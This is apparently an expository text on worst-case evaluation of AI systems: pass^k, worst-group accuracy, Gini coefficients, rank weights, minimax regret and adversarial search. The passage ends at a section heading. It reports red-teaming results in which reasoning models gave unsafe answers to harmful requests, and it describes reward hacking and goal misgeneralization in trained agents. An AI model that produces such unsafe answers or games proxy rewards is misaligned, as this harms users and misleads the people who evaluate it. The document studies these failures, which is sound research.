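Some runs fail because the evaluator loses access to the model. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes two such problems in a trial with 12 models. The daily quotas on three models' free accounts ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones, which raised those models' apparent success rates by up to 15%. Two other models depended on a single provider that kept returning errors. Scoring these failures as zeros makes them look like the agent's worst results, but leaving them out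 may remove the hardest tasks from the tail of worst results.

Khanal and colleagues count availability as part of reliability. That is reasonable for a customer buying a particular service, but less so for someone comparing models that several companies could host. For their main study, they replaced the affected models with paid versions or models available from many providers.

Scoring errors are harder to notice because they can look like consistent failures. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions across its runs, it was correct 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was correct only 41–65% of the time. Hard questions explain part of this gap, since they cause both more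 variation and more errors, but for three of the four models, variation was still linked to errors after Mehta adjusted for difficulty.

Inconsistent behaviour is therefore a useful warning sign, but consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Each model was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. On the hardest questions, the scorer marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong, but about 30% of those were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". One person made these judgements, so the exact share is uncertain. More repetitions wouldn't have revealed these scoring errors, since the scorer would have rejected the same correct answer each time.

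### How often agents succeed every time

Pass^k, the share of tasks a system completes in all k attempts, is now a common way to report inconsistency. Khanal and colleagues recount that in the original 2024 τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25% in all eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. The much higher result means that the tasks differed widely in difficulty, with GPT-4o solving some almost every time and others rarely.

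The same decline appears in newer agents. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on synthetic customer-service tasks. On the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the model succeeded on 81.6% of tasks in one attempt and 56.1% in all four attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been 44%.

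Model rankings can also change as the number of attempts rises. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models three times per task on CAR-bench, a simulated in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policy rules. Some tasks lack a necessary tool or piece of information, and the agent has to admit that it can't do what the user asks.

| Result on CAR-bench | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
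| Success in one attempt | 75.6% | 71.9% |
| Success in both of two attempts | 67.7% | 66.7% |
| Success in all three attempts | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| Success in at least one of three | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Mixed results over three attempts | 27.8% | 19.9% |

GPT-5.5 solves more of the tasks at least once, but GLM-5.2 solves slightly more in all three attempts, because GPT-5.5 has mixed results on more than a quarter of the tasks (last row). GLM-5.2's three-point lead could be due to chance, since even rankings by plain average can be unstable. Mehta estimates that single-run evaluations misrank the study's four models 29.3% of the time. Many of those errors are probably swaps between models with similar accuracies (81.5% and 79.6%, or 73.7% and 72.2%).

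Wu and colleagues then gave the models written instructions that an AI system had compiled by comparing successful and failed attempts. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts rose from 59.9% to 94.5%. The 94.5% is a poor guide to performance on new tasks, because Wu and colleagues used both the training and test sets to develop the instructions, so most of the tasks in this test had served, or could have served, as material for them. With the instructions, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in all three attempts on 70% of tasks in a hidden set, a relative improvement of 40% over the baseline. Since the instructions don't change the model itself, this suggests that many inconsistent results depend on how developers set up the agent and not only on which model they choose.

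Measures of spread are less useful for pass/fail tasks. Khanal and colleagues found that the variance of success was more than twice as high on long tasks as on short ones for the four strongest of ten models, and lower for the weakest. They interpret this as a sign that high variance reflects capability. Most of the pattern follows from the formula for the variance of a pass/fail result with success rate $p$, which is $p(1-p)$ and is highest at 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on shorter tasks to 83.2% on longer ones, which by itself would multiply the variance by 2.2, close to the reported 2.5. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, and its variance shrank because it almost always failed. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, since a system that always fails gets zero.

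When scoring allows partial credit, the average worst result can combine different kinds of failure. The dental study by Ma and colleagues, which used Worst@k, selected two cases for each of 37 criteria. Sixteen criteria concern safety and are scored either 0 or 1, while the other 21 concern treatment quality and are scored anywhere from 0 to 1. Worst@10 is the same as pass^10 on a safety case, but it may fall only slightly on a quality case. The same overall decline could therefore mean dangerous advice in a few cases or slightly weaker advice in many, so an evaluator would need to report the two groups separately.

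Grading errors can also make a run look bad. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. If a grader's marks for identical answers had roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of ten marks would be about 0.08 too low on average. The plain mean would barely change, because errors in both directions cancel out. Regrading the lowest-scoring answers would show whether the answers or the marks were unusual.

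### Different wordings and prompt formats

An evaluator can also reword a task instead of repeating it. The worst case can then be measured in two ways. One is the average score over the whole benchmark for the wording that scores lowest, which is relevant to a developer who has to choose a single prompt template. The other is the worst result on each question across all its wordings, averaged over the questions, which is more relevant when users phrase their requests however they like.

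Suppose a model answers ten questions in three equivalent wordings and misses a different one in each. It scores 90% on every wording, so its worst score is also 90%. But if a question counts only when the model answers it correctly in all three wordings, the model gets seven right and scores 70%. With many wordings, an evaluator could also report a low quantile of the wordings' average scores, such as the second worst of twenty, which depends less on one clumsy phrasing than the worst score does.

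Random variation can look like sensitivity to wording, especially under the second measure. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly however it is phrased, it will answer all ten wordings correctly only about 35% of the time. Running one wording ten times would produce the same drop, so varied wordings have to produce a larger one before it is evidence that the wording matters. Even then, someone has to check that the wordings are equivalent, because a version that omits a necessary detail is a different task.

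Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with the four prompt formats that come with τ-bench. The formats differ in how they instruct the model and how it calls its tools. Each of three models attempted the same 15 retail tasks once in each format, and the table shows how many it solved.

| Model | Tool calling | Few-shot | Act | ReAct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
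| GPT-4o | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 8.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |

GPT-4o is ahead of Haiku on average but behind it in the worst format, both by margins too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 tasks instead of 11 when Zhang and colleagues repeated its tool-calling test with nothing changed. All three models did worst with ReAct, which is more informative because it suggests that the format caused part of the drop. The formats also differ in more than wording. For example, the tool-calling version ends a run after a malformed tool call, while ReAct lets the agent continue.

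Benchmarks with simulated users include some rewording. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer and can phrase the same request differently in each run, so pass^k partly measures how well an agent copes with different wordings. But one simulated customer may cover only a narrow range of them. Zeng and colleagues trained an agent with customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2 at a temperature of 0.1, which made their replies predictable. The agent continued to do well with DeepSeek customers, but with GPT-4.1 customers its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. A second agent, trained with more varied customers at a temperature of 1.0, eventually overtook it. More runs with DeepSeek customers alone wouldn't have revealed the decline.

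## What do a system's worst tasks, groups and languages reveal?

Repeated runs of one task are random draws, so the worst tenth of a large batch estimates what the unluckiest tenth of users would get on that task. But a benchmark's makers choose its tasks, groups and languages, often expecting systems to fail on them. A system's score on the worst 10% of tasks therefore describes its performance on that benchmark and does not necessarily predict how often it will fail in use.

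Suppose the benchmark's makers replace the running example's fifth task with three close variants, and each system scores the same on all three. A now has three 30s among seven scores. Its mean falls from 79 to 65 and its score under linear weights falls from 70.1 to 51.5, although A hasn't changed. B's linear score falls only from 74.7 to 73.4. Adding variants like these doesn't change the minimum, but dividing the data more finely can. A group's accuracy is an average over its subgroups, so the worst subgroup can't do better than the group, and a finer division can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

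The choice of test affects the gap between the best and worst results, even when the groups stay the same. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' best and worst scores across English, Spanish and French. For Aya Expanse 32B, which its developer markets for its multilingual ability, the gap averaged 5.9 points on ordinary benchmarks and 25.9 points on a test of following instructions.

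### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group in the test data, became popular through research on shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can do well on average by looking at the background and still fail on waterbirds over land. In 2019, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) as a remedy. It minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples as in ordinary training.

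The WILDS benchmark followed in 2020, with datasets that capture real changes in the data between training and use. It scores comment classifiers by their worst identity group and satellite-image classifiers by their worst world region. For product reviews, where each reviewer is a group, it uses the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the worst one.

Much of this research still uses old models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) has worst-group accuracy as its main measure, but its experiments use ResNet-50 and BERT, which date from the 2010s. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 more recent models that classify an image by finding the best-matching caption. They used three tests:

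- ImageNet, which measures general accuracy over 1,000 kinds of object;
- CelebA, where the model decides whether a person is blond, with four groups formed by hair colour and gender (blond men are usually the worst group);
- UrbanCars, where the model tells city cars from country cars, with eight groups formed by the type of car, the background and a second object such as a cow or a traffic light.

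ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy fairly well on CelebA (a rank correlation of 0.68) but poorly on UrbanCars (0.27). On UrbanCars, two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

The second model's 31.2% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model is systematically wrong about one group. The background may have misled it, or it may tend to give one answer. For example, a model that called every car a city car would score 0% on four groups and 100% on the other four. The eight group scores might show which explanation is right, but the minimum alone can't.

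Larger models weren't reliably better on the worst group. In 26 comparisons where only model size varied, the larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group, where it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Curated data also did better in comparisons of matched architectures, but the averages partly reflect differences in architecture, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the gap to curation alone.

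Models that answer free-form questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best model often relied on these patterns. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen but lowered their overall performance.

Before comparing groups, an evaluator has to check that the tests for each group are comparable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that language models often protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people, but warned that raw refusal rates can mislead. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are toxic but only 20% of those about another are, the model will refuse 74% of prompts about the first group and 26% about the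 second, solely because the mix of prompts differs.

### The worst-k summary for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and attackers can tamper with those steps. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 30 tasks covering truthfulness, safety and efficiency (inefficiency means needlessly long reasoning). For each dimension, it sorted a model's task scores by risk and averaged the worst *k*, for *k* = 1, 3 and 5, which is a tail mean with a fixed number of tasks. It then compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Negative numbers in this comparison mean that the reasoning models did worse.

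| Dimension | All tasks | Worst 5 | Worst 3 | Worst 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −3.8 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −9.6 |
| Safety | −2.9 | −6.5 | −8.2 | −11.3 |
| Efficiency | −4.5 | −10.1 | −12.4 | −18.7 |

The reasoning models do worse under every summary measure, and the gap widens towards the worst results. The sizes of the gaps are harder to trust, because the twelve pairs of models in the paper's main results differ on average by 0.8, 4.9 and 14.7 points in the three dimensions, not by 3.8, 2.9 and 4.5.

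These figures are averages over pairs, so they don't show whether worst-*k* changes the order of individual models. The paper's separate results for five of the ten safety tasks show that it can. The table gives attack success rates (the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer), so lower is better.

| Model | Mean of five tasks | Worst 3 | Worst 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 32.4 |
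| o1 | 38.9 | 51.4 | 97.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 54.9 | 69.1 | 94.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 59.5 | 61.8 |

OpenAI's o1 ranks second by the mean and at *k* = 3, but last by its worst task (*k* = 1). The two LLaMA models swap places at *k* = 3 and stay swapped at *k* = 1. All of these changes come from one task, requests to violate copyright. o1 gave unsafe answers to 34 of the 35 requests, and the LLaMA reasoning version to 33. Without that task, the order by worst task would match the order in the first column.

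Sorting by success rate also treats all tasks as equally harmful. Judged by each model's worst task, o1 looks less safe than LLaMA-3.1-8B, but on requests about self-harm, o1 gave unsafe answers 35% of the time and LLaMA 62%. To address this, Chen and colleagues also summarize results on three tasks in each dimension, which experts chose before seeing any results because they were especially risky or representative. Reasoning models did worse on these as well.

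### Gini coefficients across languages

Some evaluators measure only how unequal the results are. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) applied four such measures to accuracy in 59 countries: the difference between the best and worst country, their ratio, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the Gini coefficient. The last of these is half the average gap $\Delta$ between two randomly drawn outcomes, as a fraction of the mean:

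$$G = \frac{\Delta}{2\bar{x}}.$$

Both draws can pick the same outcome, which counts as a gap of zero. The coefficient is 0 when all outcomes are equal and approaches 1 when a single outcome accounts for the whole total. A's coefficient is 0.14 and B's is 0.02.

In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) proposed using the Gini coefficient to measure fairness between languages. They tested models on four tasks in English and India's 22 officially recognized "scheduled" languages. The best models had an average coefficient of about 0.77, which indicates more inequality than the estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 that they cite for incomes worldwide.

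Most of that inequality reflects missing test data. The test of whether one sentence follows from another covered only three of the 23 languages, and the question-answering test covered four. The published figures fit a calculation that counts every untested language as zero. If a model does equally well in $m$ of $n$ languages and gets zero in the rest, its coefficient is $1 - m/n$. Even a model with perfect scores in every tested language would therefore get 0.87 on the first test and 0.83 on the second. The reported values are 0.87–0.88 and 0.83.

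Khanuja and colleagues also report coefficients for the tested languages alone, which average between 0.035 and 0.10, depending on the model and its training language. Counting untested languages as zero draws attention to their neglect, and the paper argues strongly for building test sets for them. But a model may still work in a language it hasn't been tested on, and all the models had been trained on at least 11 Indian languages.

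### Why equality alone isn't enough

A system that scored 20 on all five tasks in the running example would have a Gini coefficient of 0 and beat both A and B on that measure. After testing seven models in up to 63 languages, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) object in *DEPART* that a uniformly weak model and a uniformly strong one both get "perfect parity". In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), one measure of disparity between subgroups was near zero for every model, even Llama 3, which answered only 24% of the questions correctly on one dataset.

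The coefficient can also get worse when no score falls. If A's best score rose from 95 to 100, its Gini coefficient would increase from 0.136 to 0.144. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which uses the coefficient to compare two training methods, interprets a lower value as more even performance only "under a common mean".

A rank-weighted score avoids both problems, because raising any outcome can't lower it. One such score comes directly from the Gini coefficient. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe a measure called Sen welfare, after the economist Amartya Sen, which multiplies the mean by $1-G$. The result is the mean minus half the average gap, which is the expected worse of two draws when the same outcome can come up twice:

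$$\bar{x}\,(1-G) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(2(n-i)+1\bigr)\,x_{(i)}.$$

For five outcomes, the weights from worst to best are 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, close to the linear weights. A scores 68.3, B scores 74.4 and the uniformly weak system scores 20. The score is the mean minus a penalty for unevenness, which is based on the Gini coefficient.

Different models tend to score worst on the same languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues found substantial agreement across models in which languages were hardest, and average scores rose from 0.42 for the languages with the fewest digital resources to 0.70 for those with the most. Weighting languages by rank therefore has much the same effect as giving fixed extra weight to those with few digital resources.

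*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separates a language's difficulty from a model's shortfall. It estimates what a typical model scores in each language and task, divides the model's score by that estimate, and measures how much the ratios vary. This helps a developer find languages where a model does worse than other models. But if all models do equally badly in a language, each gets a normal ratio even though its users get poor answers.

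### Should every group count once, or every user?

All these scores count each language once, however many people speak it. The toxicity competition's power mean likewise counted each identity group once, whatever its size. The alternative is to weight by population, and Khanuja and colleagues describe a formula from Blasi and colleagues that allows either choice. If language $l$ has $n_l$ speakers, its weight is proportional to $n_l^{\,\tau}$. Setting $\tau$ to 0 counts every language equally, and setting it to 1 counts every speaker equally. The table applies this formula to the speaker numbers in the Indian study.

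| Exponent | Hindi (692 million speakers) | Bodo (1.6 million speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 44.2% | 0.1% |

Khanuja and colleagues use an exponent of 1 for their main measure of diversity because they want to measure the benefit to all speakers. If a developer can improve only one language, a gain in Hindi reaches over 400 times as many people as the same gain in Bodo.

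Cousins gives another reason to use population weights: dividing a group into subgroups with equal results then leaves the total unchanged. When each group counts once, the same division can change the total. Suppose a group with 10% of the users scores 50 and everyone else scores 90. Linear weights give 63.3. If the evaluator splits the larger group into three parts that all score 90, the result rises to 74, although no user's experience has changed.

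The argument for equal weights is that small groups otherwise have almost no effect on the total. With an exponent of 1, raising Hindi's score by a quarter of a point adds more to the total than raising Bodo's from 0 to 100. Weighting by current users instead of speakers creates a further problem, because people avoid a system that fails in their language, which reduces that language's weight. Han and colleagues note that a plain average over groups implicitly treats them as equally important, which suits an evaluator who thinks every community is entitled to a working system.

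Rank weights can also take population into account. The evaluator sorts the groups from worst to best, gives each a stretch of the scale from 0 to 1 equal to its share of users, and adds up the weighting function $\varphi$ over that stretch. With $\varphi(p) = 2(1-p)$, the function for the worse of two draws, the group with 10% of the users gets

$$\int_0^{0.1} 2(1-p)\,dp = 0.19$$

of the weight. The score is 82.4, compared with a population-weighted mean of 86, and splitting the larger group no longer changes it.

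This protects a small group only up to a point. The function never exceeds 2, so it can at most double a group's weight, and Bodo would get about 0.2% even if it came last. A tail mean over the worst-served 10% of speakers multiplies the weight by ten, which still gives Bodo only about 1%. For a failure in Bodo to affect the result noticeably, an evaluator has to count languages as well as speakers in the score, or set a minimum standard for each language.

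## How do rank weights relate to minimax and adversarial testing?

An evaluator can weight groups by population only if they know who will use a system and for what. Otherwise, they can imagine an opponent who picks the mix of tasks that gives the system the lowest score. Every tail-weighted score can be read this way, with the weights limiting how much of the mix the opponent can put on the tasks with the worst results.

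### The opponent behind the weights

Suppose the evaluator fixes the five linear weights, from 5/15 down to 1/15, and the opponent decides which task gets which weight. Take two tasks with scores $x < y$ and weights $u < v$, so that the better result has the larger weight. If the opponent swaps the two weights, the total changes by

$$(v-u)(x-y),$$

which is negative. The opponent can keep lowering the total this way until the largest weight is on the worst result, the next largest on the second worst, and so on. That arrangement is the rank-weighted score, so

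$$S = \min_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\pi(i)}\,x_i,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of assigning the weights to the tasks. Mathematicians call this result the rearrangement inequality.

The opponent can assign the weights to system A's scores in 120 ways. If it puts 5/15 on the 88 and 4/15 on the 30, and arranges the other three weights to make the total as low as possible, the total is 73.9. Swapping the 5/15 and 4/15 gives 70.1, which is A's score under linear weights and the lowest possible total. Reversing the order of all five weights then gives 87.9. The average over all 120 assignments is the ordinary mean of 79.

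A rank-weighted score equals the lowest score an opponent could get by rearranging its weights only if it is tail-weighted. A's interquartile mean, which uses weights of 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, is 90, but an opponent could rearrange those weights to put the 0.4 on the 30 and get 65.4.

The opponent may also average several assignments. *Drago* (2024), a paper on training algorithms, lets the opponent choose any ordering of the weights or any average of these orderings, a set called the permutahedron. Averaging doesn't help the opponent, since an average of several totals is never below the smallest of them. But it lets the weights be read as limits on each task's share of the total weight. The opponent can choose any mix in which no task has a share above $w_1$, no two tasks together have more than $w_1+w_2$, and so on. Under linear weights with five tasks, these limits are 33%, 60%, 80%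 and 93% for one, two, three and four tasks.

The weights therefore set limits on how far the mix of tasks in use may differ from the benchmark's. If users' requests stay within those limits, and A does as well on each kind of request as it did in testing, A will average at least 70.1. This minimum doesn't cover kinds of request that the benchmark left out. The rank-weighted score also compares each system on its own worst mix, so B's higher score doesn't mean that B would do better on every mix, and A leads by three points on the benchmark's equal mix.

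A tail mean corresponds to a simpler limit, where the opponent may put at most $1/k$ of the weight on any task. The opponent's best strategy is to put $1/k$ on each of the $k$ worst tasks, which gives the mean of the worst $k$ scores. With $k = 2$, the opponent splits the weight equally between A's 30 and 88 and gets 59. With no limit, the opponent puts all the weight on the 30, which gives the minimum. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) describes the same link for continuous outcomes, where the tail mean is the worst average over a family of probability distributions. A mean of the worst 10% allows any outcome to become at most ten times as common as in the test data, so that summary could multiply Bodo's weight by at most ten.

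*Combinatorial optimization problems with uncertain costs and the OWA criterion* (2013) notes that with $K$ outcomes and non-increasing weights, the largest weight lies between $1/K$ and 1. Multiplying it by the number of tasks shows how much more common a single task may become:

| Weights | Largest increase in one task's share |
|---|---|
| Equal | None |
| Linear, 5 tasks | 1.67 times |
| Linear, many tasks | Just under 2 times |
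| Expected worst of $k$ draws | $k$ times |
| Geometric, ratio 1/2, 50 tasks | 25 times |

Linear weights are milder than they may look, so an evaluator who thinks a rare kind of request could become five times as common needs steeper weights.

We can also limit the opponent with a bonus for spreading its choices evenly, instead of a cap. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) give such a bonus to an opponent that chooses how often an agent trains on each environment. Without the bonus, the opponent would pick only the environment where the agent does worst, and the agent would learn little else. If we apply their formula to our scores, the opponent's weight on a score $x$ is proportional to $e^{-x/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\alpha = 20$, A's worst task gets 84% of the weight and B's gets 24%.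 As in a power mean, the weights depend on the size of the scores.

### Minimax regret

Maximin means choosing the system with the highest minimum score. With losses instead of scores, the same rule minimises the largest loss, so it is called minimax. Research on worst-group accuracy applies this rule to groups of people or images.

The rule has a weakness when some tasks are harder than others for every system. Suppose two new systems, F and G, attempt two tasks, X and Y.

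| | Task X | Task Y | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known score | 40 | 95 | | |
| System F | 40 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| System G | 35 | 90 | 35 | 5 |

F has the higher minimum, but only because it does slightly better on a task where nobody does well. It falls far short of what is possible on Y. Regret measures this shortfall. If $b_i$ is the best score known to be attainable on task $i$, a system's largest regret is

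$$\max_i\,(b_i - x_i).$$

The minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in the early 1950s, is to choose the system whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is G. On any mix of X and Y, G averages within 5 points of the best known results, while F can fall 35 points short.

An evaluator can apply other rank weights to regrets too, giving more weight to the larger ones. Under equal weights, switching from scores to regrets never changes the order, because it subtracts the same average from every system. Under unequal weights it can, because it changes which task counts as a system's worst. (Dividing each score by the best known one has a similar effect. F's lowest ratio is 0.63 and G's is 0.88.)

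The difference matters most when some tasks are impossible. Every system then has a minimum score of zero, but an impossible task adds no regret because even the best possible agent would fail it (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) uses this property to train agents. An opponent designs environments in which the agent's regret is high, so the environments tend to be difficult but solvable.

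*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of training with ordinary training and with maximin. In one test, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, going to the corner loses at most one point in a hundred on average. Ordinary training therefore does little to teach the mouse the right goal, whereas an opponent that looks for high regret would choose the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

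In two of the three environments, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. When the opponent was given the best attainable score in each maze, the most flexible regret-based method worked in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 0.001%. Maximin training didn't produce agents competent in any maze, because the opponent could choose mazes in which no agent can score.

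This is good evidence for using regret to select training tasks, but weaker evidence for using it as a benchmark score, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged the trained agents by their average return on mazes that distinguished the goals.

Regret can be too lenient a criterion for deciding whether to deploy a system at all. If the best known system gives good medical advice in 40% of cases, a system that matches it has zero regret, but most patients still get bad advice. An evaluator could set a minimum standard first and then use regret to choose among the systems that meet it.

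Regret can also help when evaluators disagree about the weights. Viappiani uses it to choose a winner when the points for each place are uncertain, and argues that judging each candidate by the points that favour it most is often too optimistic. We can do the same with rank weights. Across all tail-weighted scores, A leads B by at most 3 points, under the mean, and trails it by at most 42, under the minimum. The maximum regret is therefore 3 for choosing B and 42 for choosing A.

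### When nobody knows the best attainable score

The best score so far is only a lower bound on what is possible. Suppose a new system scores 75 on task X. F's largest regret stays at 35, but G's rises from 5 to 40, so F now ranks first even though neither system has changed. The order reverses once the best known score on X passes 70. A regret-based ranking, like a ranking by mean rank, can depend on which other systems researchers have tested.

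For some tasks, an evaluator can calculate the best possible score. In the third of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Their program finds the best score by checking 21,600 possible collection orders. This kind of calculation isn't feasible for most realistic tasks. *TRACED* (2025) explains that existing training methods therefore rely on substitutes, such as the highest return the agent has achieved on the task.

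That substitute fails when good results are hard to reach by chance. If an agent has never scored above 30 on a task where 90 is possible, its estimated regret is near zero, so the task seems to need no attention. In the keys-and-chests environment, the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score this way.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two common estimates of regret on 2,500 simulated navigation tasks for a robot. The estimates tracked how often the agent succeeded, not how much it could still improve. Training methods that used them kept returning to tasks the agent had already mastered. Training worked well when it instead used the failure rate on tasks known to be solvable, which is close to true regret. The same failure rate worked poorly when the pool included unsolvable tasks, because the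 method then favoured those.

Even when regret is calculated exactly, it may be impossible to reduce it to zero on every task. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and nothing indicates which. An agent that knew the answer would always succeed, but an agent that doesn't know must have a regret of at least 50 percentage points for one of the two positions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall when the largest regret can't be reduced further, because the opponent keeps choosing tasks on which no more progress is possible. If a benchmark scored systems only by their largest regret, one such task could give many systems the same score and hide their differences on every other task. Giving some weight to the smaller regrets would reveal those differences.

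### The worst result in a suite and the worst that a search can find

So far the opponent has only reweighted the evaluator's existing results. Adversarial testers look for new cases in which the system fails, so the result depends on how hard they look.

If a random case causes a failure with probability $q$, the chance of finding at least one failure in $m$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

A system that fails in 1% of cases has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. A system that fails in 0.1% of cases has the same chance in 1,000 tries, so the two look equally bad if testers try the safer one ten times as often. With 10,000 tries on each, testers will almost certainly find a failure in both, so the worst result no longer distinguishes them.

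Random search is a form of rank weighting because its expected result is the expected worst of $m$ draws, where the number of tries, $m$, sets the weights. With 100 tries, the worst 1% of cases gets 63% of the weight. A skilled tester, or a program that learns from each failed attempt, reaches bad cases sooner, so a useful report includes how the testers searched and what they could see of the system, as well as the number of tries.

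A valid failure found by adversarial search proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe. A random sample of cases can estimate how common failures are, but it may miss rare ones. Testers can also bias a comparison by searching for system A's failures and then using those cases as a fixed suite for every system, because the suite would contain A's weak points but not necessarily system B's.

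Rutherford and colleagues designed a test that measures how an agent performs on the randomly sampled environments where it does worst. They generate 10,000 random environments, discarding unsolvable ones as they go, and have the agent attempt each one ten times. They then select the few per cent where it did worst, run it on them again, and report its average success rate in these new attempts. Because every environment is solvable, an agent's failure rate is close to its regret, so this average also summarises its largest regrets.

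The second set of attempts removes a bias. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success in each of the 10,000 environments. After ten attempts in each, its success rate in the worst 1% of environments would be about 58% by luck alone. If those environments were rerun, its success rate there would return to about 90%.

Most of the training methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared did about equally well on a set of hand-designed mazes. Their own method, which trains on tasks the agent solves only some of the time, was clearly ahead when each method was scored on its worst random mazes. But when they reduced the maximum number of walls from 60 to 30, the methods performed very similarly on their worst mazes too. The result therefore depends on how the evaluator generates environments, even with a large sample.

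Monette and colleagues used the same test. In the maze environment, where they could calculate regret exactly, agents trained against their regret-seeking opponent did much better than any others on the worst mazes. In a more complex environment, where they could not calculate it exactly, their method did considerably better than earlier ones only when the opponent looked for tasks of intermediate difficulty instead of high regret.

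### How the opponent's limits affect the result

Testers also have to decide what the opponent may change. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark that adds disturbances to reinforcement-learning tasks, warns that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect how algorithms compare. In one example, gravity varies at random from its normal value on Earth, 9.81 m/s², to about twice that. Averaging over this range measures performance under typical disturbances, whereas an opponent would choose the value at which the algorithm performs worst. Widening the range can lower this worst-case score but cannot raise it.

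Changing the limits on the opponent can also change which agent does best in the worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies agents trained on a proxy, a reward that only partly reflects what their designers want. In its worst-case tests, an opponent chooses a true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. An agent trained against this opponent had the highest worst-case return. When the test limited the opponent to linear reward functions, an agent trained under that limit did best instead. A single worst-case score may therefore reflect the match between training and testing as much as general robustness.

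An opponent that reacts to the agent isn't necessarily harsher than one that doesn't. Before running their experiment, Zhang and colleagues predicted that agents would do worse when faults increased with the agent's progress than when faults stayed constant at the same average level. They tested three models on 20 seeds under each condition. The benchmark's original scorer, which mainly checks format, showed a small effect for GPT-5 (0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the data GPT-5 submitted were equally correct under both conditions.

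In the experiment with a limit on requests, increasing faults lowered the scores of all three models. But a script that just retried every failed request lost 0.096, more than any of the models, so the models' losses again reflect the limit more than their decisions. The faults followed a schedule that responded to progress, but nobody searched for each model's weaknesses.

### One attack for all tasks or the worst attack on each

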